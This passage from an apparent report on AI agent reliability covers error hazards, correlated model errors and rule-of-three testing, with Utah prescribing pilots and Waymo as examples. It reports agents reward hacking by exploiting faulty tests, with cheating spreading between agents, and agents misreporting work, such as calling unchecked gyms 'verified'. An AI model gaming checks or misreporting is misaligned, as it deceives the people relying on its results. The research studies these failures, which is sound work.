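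| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |

The apparent hazard falls from 30% to 19%, although no agent became less likely to fail during any task. Most early failures come from hard tasks, so the remaining successes at longer lengths come increasingly from easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Success curves alone, however precise, can't show that the hazard falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty, or from tasks in which the hazard rises from start to finish. The same is true of METR's type of curve, unless it is steep. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

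Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task will usually succeed or fail together. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed in 81% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, which averages 53%. That is also the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task, and the match is what a constant hazard produces. Zhao's general formula, for a model in which tasks differ only by a multiplier on their hazard, is

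P(two runs of length t both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. When Zhao compared runs from separate batches, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five models in the newer release that could be compared this way. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release that METR had timed people doing, the result was unclear for all ten leading models.

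These estimates also assume that the first hour of a three-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption in four preregistered experiments (the design and main analyses were fixed in advance). The model received a starting number and two lists, a and b, and had to compute x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k repeatedly. Each short problem had 24 steps, and its long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length.

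Two open models were less likely to get the same steps right when those steps were part of a longer task. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Two more experiments on the same model gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 points. The fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps and gave a gap of 31.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half.

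The hazard also rose within runs, at least on some problems. If the hazard is constant or falling, the chance of completing 48 steps of a given problem is at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. Qwen3-8B's success rate at 48 steps was 50 to 63 percentage points below that minimum, and gpt-oss-20b's at 96 steps was 13 points below the corresponding minimum. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh problem, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to that of a short task.

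This is good evidence that a hazard can rise, but it comes from two small models doing arithmetic. Neither used tools or received feedback that could have exposed a mistake, whereas agents on METR's tasks often have both. It is still unknown whether the hazard rises or falls for those agents.

### What happened inside 95 failed runs

Success rates don't show where in a run things went wrong. To find out, Wang and colleagues examined their 95 failed runs, which came from six systems of cooperating agents and mostly involved answering research questions. For each run, the language model Claude identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. No one checked how closely people would agree with its choices.

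In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in those runs, and Claude chose a step within one of theirs 59% of the time. In 37 runs Claude placed the origin earlier than they had, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption that an agent later acted on.

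In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

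Noticing trouble didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, mostly by replanning or retrying. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents repeated the same loop with different actions.

Wang and colleagues give an example of this from another collection of runs. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Each report was consistent with the ones before it, but the agent based them all on the belief that Alex had received the message.

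The 18% figure does not show that the risk of error is highest early in a run. It describes only runs that failed, so it leaves out early errors that agents repaired before succeeding and runs that passed the same point safely. Failure can also lengthen a run, as it did with the 81 turns of waiting, which makes the original mistake look earlier as a share of the run. And because the annotator looked for the earliest relevant fault, later ones could not raise the median. The study is better evidence that errors persist once made, but it can't show how often agents recover, because it excludes runs in which they recovered fully and went on to succeed.

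### The same task done by a script

A script that adds up the month's refunds runs the same lines for the last refund as for the first. If one record contains a word where the script expects a number, the script halts at that record every time it runs. If the code wrongly counts cancelled refunds as paid, it does so for every cancelled refund. Once the inputs are fixed, each step is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so p^N, which treats each of N steps as having an independent chance p of being right, describes a script badly.

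Errors can still spread through a script's data. If a total is wrong after the tenth refund, it remains wrong after the eleventh. But the error doesn't change the code that adds the eleventh refund, whereas an agent's error becomes part of the text it uses to choose its next action. A script also can't recover from an error unless a programmer wrote a way for it to do so, as with Knight Capital's router. An agent may notice its error, though the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs mostly didn't.

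The code around an agent can also fail the way a script does. In 25 of 58 failed runs of one system in the public data, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding code then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the dataset's labels attributed the failure to another agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

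### What measurement would settle it

To find out how the hazard behaves, researchers need to record more than whether each run succeeded. Zhao shows that checkpoints fixed in advance would supply much of the missing data, especially if the same task exists in two lengths. For the shop's accounts, a tester could prepare 100 months with 48 refunds each, and a short version of each that stops after 24. The agent would do each version many times, and a checking program would record whether the total was right after 12, 24, 36 and 48 refunds.

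Comparing the two versions after 24 refunds would show whether a longer task makes the same steps harder. Comparing successive checkpoints within the long version, month by month, would show whether the hazard rises or falls without mixing easy months with hard ones. The program should record both the first error and any later repair, to distinguish agents that make errors and correct them from those that rarely make errors but never correct them.

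The tester should also insert a wrong total after ten refunds in a random half of the runs, much as Sinha and colleagues rewrote their models' histories. If the agent keeps the wrong total and makes more new mistakes than before, its errors lead to more errors. If it soon corrects the total and is then as accurate as in the unaltered runs, they don't. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Zhao ran such a test on agents working with tools, and the results may well differ between models and between kinds of work.

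## How risk grows across many separate decisions

A wrong entry in the shop's running total makes every later total wrong. Refund errors, however, add up instead of compounding, because a wrong refund usually doesn't affect the next customer's claim. For refunds, the shop therefore needs to know how many will go wrong in an average month and how much worse a bad month could be.

If the shop issues N refunds and each has probability p of being wrong, the expected number of errors is Np. With p = 0.001, that is one error in 1,000 refunds and ten in 10,000. This holds even if the errors depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

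The chance of at least one error does depend on how the errors are related. If they are independent, all N refunds are right with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and independent errors, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for 100 refunds and 63% for 1,000. If a single fault would instead make all 1,000 refunds wrong, and they are otherwise all right, the chance of any error falls to 0.1%, but an error then affects all 1,000 customers. The expected number of errors in 1,000 refunds is one in both cases.

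Most systems lie between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between errors on any two refunds, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Each refund contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × p(1 − p). Adding these up gives

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The shop can expect 10 errors in 10,000 refunds, with a standard deviation of about 3 if r = 0 and about 32 if r = 0.01. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that once the shop knows one refund is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

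Even p and r together aren't enough to tell you how many errors a bad month will have. Here are three shops that each decide 10,000 refund requests a month and average 10 errors.

| Shop | Pattern of errors | Standard deviation | Months with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent | 3 | Nearly all |
| B | None in ten months out of eleven, about 110 in the other | 32 | 9% |
| C | About 10 in almost every month, but all 10,000 refunds wrong in one month out of 100,000 | 32 | Nearly all |

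Shops B and C have the same p and the same r. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) similarly proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails at once. In Chen's test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

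Counting errors also ignores their severity. If an ordinary error costs $60, ten a month cost the shop $600. Suppose each refund also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of an error that costs $2 million, such as paying every customer on file. This adds $2,000 a month to the expected loss, more than three times the cost of the ordinary errors. Yet the shop has a 94% chance of going five years without such an error, so its accounts would probably show a loss of $600 a month.

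### The same claim, decided five times

Giving an agent the same case several times can show whether its errors repeat or vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, where agents handle airline customers' bookings and refunds. They left out another 24 airline tasks because the tasks or their answers contained errors.

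Each agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The study scored the agents on twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2s − 1)²

Five successes or five failures in five attempts score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. In one of the paper's examples, an agent approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two, which would score 0.04.

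Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports average consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Even a score of 0.87 implies that roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had a different outcome in at least one of the five runs. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is accurate. The least accurate agent succeeded only 17% of the time but scored 0.80, largely because it kept failing the same tasks.

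Rabanser and colleagues also had a model reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. According to the dashboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy on the reworded tasks. Most were more robust to simulated tool failures than to rewording.

Overall reliability, an average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. How small the overall improvement looks depends partly on the scale. The dashboard's overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the worst agent is more than twice as far from a perfect score as the best.

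Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability makes reliability redundant only at perfect accuracy, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. They add that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that testers keep creating harder tasks as agents improve. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can still differ in an important way. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which engineers can find and assign to people, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

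The reply works well for today's agents on difficult tasks but less well for a shop whose refunds aren't getting harder. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, but at 99% it can't be below 0.96. Most of the run-to-run variation disappears well before accuracy is perfect. The remaining errors can still matter, since a 1% error rate across 10,000 refunds affects 100 customers.

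Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. On the airline tasks, the most common safety violation was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so the counts contain some errors.

### Bias and variance

Running a claim several times helps only if the agent's errors vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error with a standard formula:

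error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer over many attempts. Variance is the spread of the attempts around that average. Suppose the right decision is to pay for the kettle, and the agent refuses with probability q. If a refusal counts as 1 and a payment as 0, the formula becomes

q = q² + q(1 − q)

An agent that refuses 90% of the time has a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so its error is mostly systematic. If it refuses 30% of the time, the figures are 0.09 and 0.21, and most of the error is variance. If the shop ran the agent five times and followed the majority, a 30% error rate would fall to 16%, but a 90% error rate would rise to 99%.

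Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for actions. A shop can get several opinions before it makes a payment, but some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be repeated and averaged.

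Across the models tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually go with longer reasoning, but longer attempts at the same question also had a higher variance share, with similar accuracy. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the variance share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

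A model can have a high variance share and still make few errors. In the kettle example the share is 1 − q, so it rises as wrong refusals become rarer. The tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to make up most of its error as it becomes more capable.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Agents from different shops may make the same mistakes, so a customer wrongly refused a refund for a kettle by one might have been refused by another too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.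 In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

The study also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the firms were right to reject them.

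Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Under certain conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm more accurate than their own evaluators that both firms would rationally adopt, even though together they would hire better people without it. A nearly perfect algorithm would still improve hiring.

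Hedden and Raghavan (2026) later helped narrow this worry in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that a variety of algorithms can pool more information, but note that a single system combining all of them could do at least as well, if it proved practical. The argument about exclusion doesn't apply to refunds or unemployment benefits, because the number of valid claims isn't fixed in advance. An error that every system shares can therefore turn away one claimant without making room for another.

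Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models accept the same false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their separate error rates:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each wrongly accept 10% of invalid refund claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 1% of them. If their errors correlate at r = 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family using one method of reading the models' internal activity, both would accept 4.2%. At r = 0.26, the average across families, both would accept 3.3%. In the actual tests, which used open models, mixing families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models, shared acceptance rose slightly.

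Adding judges helps less than their number suggests when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of the nine models had an average correlation (r) of 0.39. Dividing 9 by 1 + 8r, the same factor as in the variance formula, gives about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

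### Written rules repeat mistakes too

A script with a wrong rule makes the same mistake in every matching case, but its monthly total of errors may still be steady. If parcels go astray independently, the script's errors are also independent, and the correlation between them, r, is close to zero until something like a postal strike delays many parcels at once.

Different programmers can also make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a popular method for making software safer, in which several people write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Researchers had usually calculated the method's benefits by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Nancy Leveson's later work underlies the continuity view.

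Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs made two or more programs fail, and two of those inputs made eight fail. Given each program's failure rate, only about 126 inputs would have made two or more fail if the programs had failed independently.

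About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave different results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They warned that the result came from one small application and didn't show that multiple versions were useless.

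In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The excess was smaller than among the students, but this count doesn't reflect how many programs failed on each input. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in most of those pairs the two programs came from different coding products. Many of the agents computed the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

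Taking the majority vote of three programs still reduced average failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. The programs are rule-based, so the study also illustrates how learned agents can introduce the same fault into many pieces of conventional software.

### Errors that spread between agents

These programs' shared errors came from a common cause, such as a hard problem. Agents can also pick up errors by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

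Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

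In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Catching cheats only partly stopped later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

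Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. In a separate experiment, however, seeing an accepted cheat on one problem raised the rate of cheating on the next problem in the same conversation from 32% to 70%.

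When agents can see each other's work, the expected number of errors is still Np, but p has to be their error rate under that condition. Testing an agent alone would give the wrong p. If a shop's agents looked up past refunds as precedents, one wrong approval might lead to more, whereas a script wouldn't change its conditions after reading another script's output unless someone had programmed it to.

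Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues independently found that reward hacking can spread between coding agents, including from small open models to stronger commercial ones. Vaid reports that an earlier Claude model in that study copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance may depend on its version and the setting.

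### Which pattern does more harm

Agents' errors can vary from run to run and still be highly correlated between systems. Suppose 1% of claims are confusing, and every shop's agent gets those wrong 70% of the time and gets all others right. A customer who resubmits a confusing claim might get a different decision. But the errors of two shops' agents on the same claims would have a correlation of about 0.7, because they all fall on the same 1%. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found so much variation while Kim and colleagues found so much agreement. It would also fit the 141 moments at which fourteen fast systems all chose wrongly.

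Scattered errors are worse when a single error would be ruinous because, for a given p, independent errors make it more likely that at least one will happen. Shop A has an error almost every month, while shop B has errors in only one month out of eleven. Scattered errors also make treatment less equal, since customers with identical claims get different answers. Customers can also gain by resubmitting invalid claims. If an agent wrongly approves an invalid claim 5% of the time, a customer who submits it 14 times has a 51% chance of being paid.

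Repeated errors are worse when losses grow faster than the number of mistakes, or when the same people keep bearing the losses. A shop can probably absorb ten bad refunds every month, but 10,000 at once might bankrupt it. If every copy of a system refuses a customer for the same reason, appealing to another copy won't help. Repetition does make errors easier to find and reverse. In Michigan, officials could trace thousands of bad fraud findings to one formula, though they still took 22 months to switch off the automatic findings.

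None of these studies measured r for agents at work or compared it with r for scripts doing the same job. A company could do both by logging the two systems' decisions on the same claims and having people who can't see those decisions supply the right answers. It would also run a sample of claims through its own agent several times to measure consistency, and once through other developers' agents to find shared errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes a similar comparison for programs, using twelve models and 224 problems.

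The log would have to cover model updates, policy changes and a disruption such as a postal strike, because data from a few calm weeks couldn't distinguish shop A from shop C. If the agents can look up past decisions, the shop should also turn off that access for a randomly chosen half of the agents. A higher error rate in the half with access would suggest that the agents were learning mistakes from each other.

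## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare error

Suppose the shop's manager tests the agent on 1,000 claims before letting it pay refunds unsupervised, and it decides all of them correctly. An agent that gets one claim in 2,000 wrong would still have a 61% chance of passing this test, so the manager needs to know which error rates passing it rules out.

### The rule of three

If the agent errs on each claim with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

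(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three, and it puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n clean trials. For the manager's 1,000 claims, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of that size would come out clean.

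To show that the agent makes fewer than one error in 10,000 decisions, the manager needs about 30,000 trials without an error. Checking each one for five minutes would take 2,500 hours. Even then, the next million decisions could contain up to about 100 errors. A single mistake during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If an engineer changes the agent to fix that mistake, the earlier trials were of a different system and strictly shouldn't count.

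Rarer errors take many more trials to rule out. The shop's imaginary $2 million mistake had a one in ten million chance of happening on each refund. Showing that it is no more likely than that would take 30 million trials without the mistake, or 250 years of refunds at 10,000 a month.

The rule also assumes that the test claims resemble the later ones and that someone grades them correctly. Correlated errors weaken the result too, because 30,000 claims from one calm month can't be used to estimate the error rate during a postal strike.

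### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. In this report's terms, the AI only recommends during the first stage and begins making delegated decisions with patient 101.

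An earlier Utah pilot lets another company's AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10% of later renewals. The rule of three gives the following bounds for error-free records of these lengths.

| Decisions, all correct | 95% upper bound on error rate | Chance of this record if one decision in 500 is wrong |
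|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 37% |

A record of 100 prescriptions without a mistake would be good evidence that the AI gets fewer than one in twenty wrong, because at that rate it would have less than a 1% chance of a clean record. But its error rate could easily be 1%, which would give it a 37% chance of a clean record. A clean record after 500 prescriptions would make a 1% rate very unlikely, but it would still be compatible with up to about 60 errors among the next 10,000 patients.

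The record would be even weaker evidence about patients with unusual needs. Suppose one patient in 200 has an allergy that rules out the obvious treatment. The first 500 patients would include only two or three such patients on average, and an AI that missed half of these allergies would have a 29% chance of a clean record.

The weekly samples will slowly add to the evidence. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week for 50 weeks and found nothing wrong, the total would rise to 1,500 and the bound would fall to 0.2%, provided Nolla hadn't changed the system in the meantime. Sampling is also a poor way to catch individual mistakes. If the AI made ten errors and reviewers checked a random 10% of its prescriptions, they would have a 35% chance of missing all ten.

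Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the harm an error can do. A poorly chosen acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong dose of a heart drug, so the short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the first 500 reviews do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The agreement runs for 12 months and states that the permission is not an endorsement.

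### When written rules escape the limit

The refund script needs only eight tests instead of 30,000, because it has three true-or-false conditions and therefore eight combinations. A tester who has read the code can cover them all with claims made on day 30 or 31, for $200 or $200.01, with "unopened" ticked or unticked. Testing other values is unnecessary because the code treats a claim on day 45 exactly as it treats one on day 46. The tester can also prove some facts without running the code, such as that it never pays a claim above $200.

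An agent's makers usually can't draw that inference from one case to the next. If the agent handles day 45 correctly, it will probably handle day 46 correctly too, but no written condition guarantees it.

Testing the script completely shows only that it follows its conditions. It would pass all eight tests and still refuse the kettle, because the error is in the choice to use the order date.

The same limit often applies to large rule-based systems. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10^18 combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need over 36,000 years to try them all. Many programs also depend on what happened earlier, as Knight Capital's router depended on an old flag and a missing counter. Proof can cover more cases than testing, but Johnson and Butler, writing at NASA about systems that included aircraft controls, warned in *Design for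 Validation* that it is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Researchers have since used proof on some complicated modern software. Qin and colleagues verified a system for running language models, though their proofs don't cover whether a model decides well.

When engineers can neither check every case nor prove that a system is correct, they have to count trials. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and another NASA engineer, George Finelli, examines this problem for software whose failure could kill people. Such software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand.

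Even deterministic software has a failure rate, because nobody knows when it will receive an input that triggers a hidden fault. Butler and Finelli looked at two ways to reduce the testing needed. One was to fit a curve to the failures seen as engineers remove faults and then extend it, but this didn't reduce the testing enough. The other was the multi-version method that Knight and Leveson had tested, but experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

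Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They argued that the most demanding requirements are often beyond what engineers can demonstrate, even where the software might in fact meet them. A simple calculation shows how little a clean record can add. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the error rate and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n will also be clean is

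(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is about one half. On this reasoning, a tester who knew nothing else about Nolla's AI and saw it get 500 prescriptions right would give it even odds of getting the next 500 right.

Makers of safety-critical software can also inspect the code, prove properties of its most important parts and keep those parts simple. An agent's makers have much less evidence of that kind, so they depend more on trials.

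### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The table gives the estimated distances for deaths and for reported injuries, which were about 70 times as common.

| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
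|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if the cars have none at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Smaller improvements take more driving to detect, and showing that the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish the cars' safety by test driving before releasing them, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulations and other methods. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that would change as evidence came in.

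The evidence has since come from cars carrying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. These figures include every such crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

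Human drivers in those areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that they do better. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of Kalra and Paddock's report. The company could hardly have had today's evidence before it began carrying the public.

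Waymo still doesn't compare deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles needed, but that threshold assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes motorways. Its comparison with human drivers is also limited because the human figures exclude motorways, none of the cities gets much snow, and the method doesn't adjust for time of day. The comparison pools several software versions, so a fault in the newest one might not show up in the average for some time.

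Waymo calculated the comparison itself, though it used crash reports that it must file with the government and published the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, did its own analysis of an earlier period. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, it counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

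The reduction from 58 serious crashes to 3 strongly supports the error-rate view on a task where errors are frequent enough to count. Gaps in the comparison can't easily explain such a large difference. But collecting this evidence also put people outside the company at risk, and for many other uses of agents, nobody keeps a comparable record of errors.

### Getting more from fewer tests

In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objected to Kalra and Paddock that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only how many miles it has driven. Developers have good reasons for some confidence in the car before it carries passengers, and safe miles add to it. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that final confidence depends heavily on initial confidence. That initial confidence may be quite high for a car whose brakes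 and sensors have been tested separately, but for a new agent whose makers can't explain its choices, it would itself have to come mostly from tests.

Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Suppose one claim in 1,000 resembles the kettle case. If the agent gets 3,000 such claims right, the bound on its error rate for them is 0.1%, so errors of this kind should affect at most about one claim in a million. Reaching that one-in-a-million bound with ordinary claims would take 3 million. But concentrating on hard cases leaves the other 999 claims in every 1,000 untested, and the agent may make mistakes where a person wouldn't look for them.

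Waymo used this approach when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations covered only situations in which human drivers had crashed, which are unlikely to include one like the crash of Cruise's robotaxi, which stopped halfway through a turn.

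A more ambitious idea is to measure how close the system comes to failing on each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in 1% of attempts, and they call this share the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

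1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular bad answer from the model's scores.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger number.

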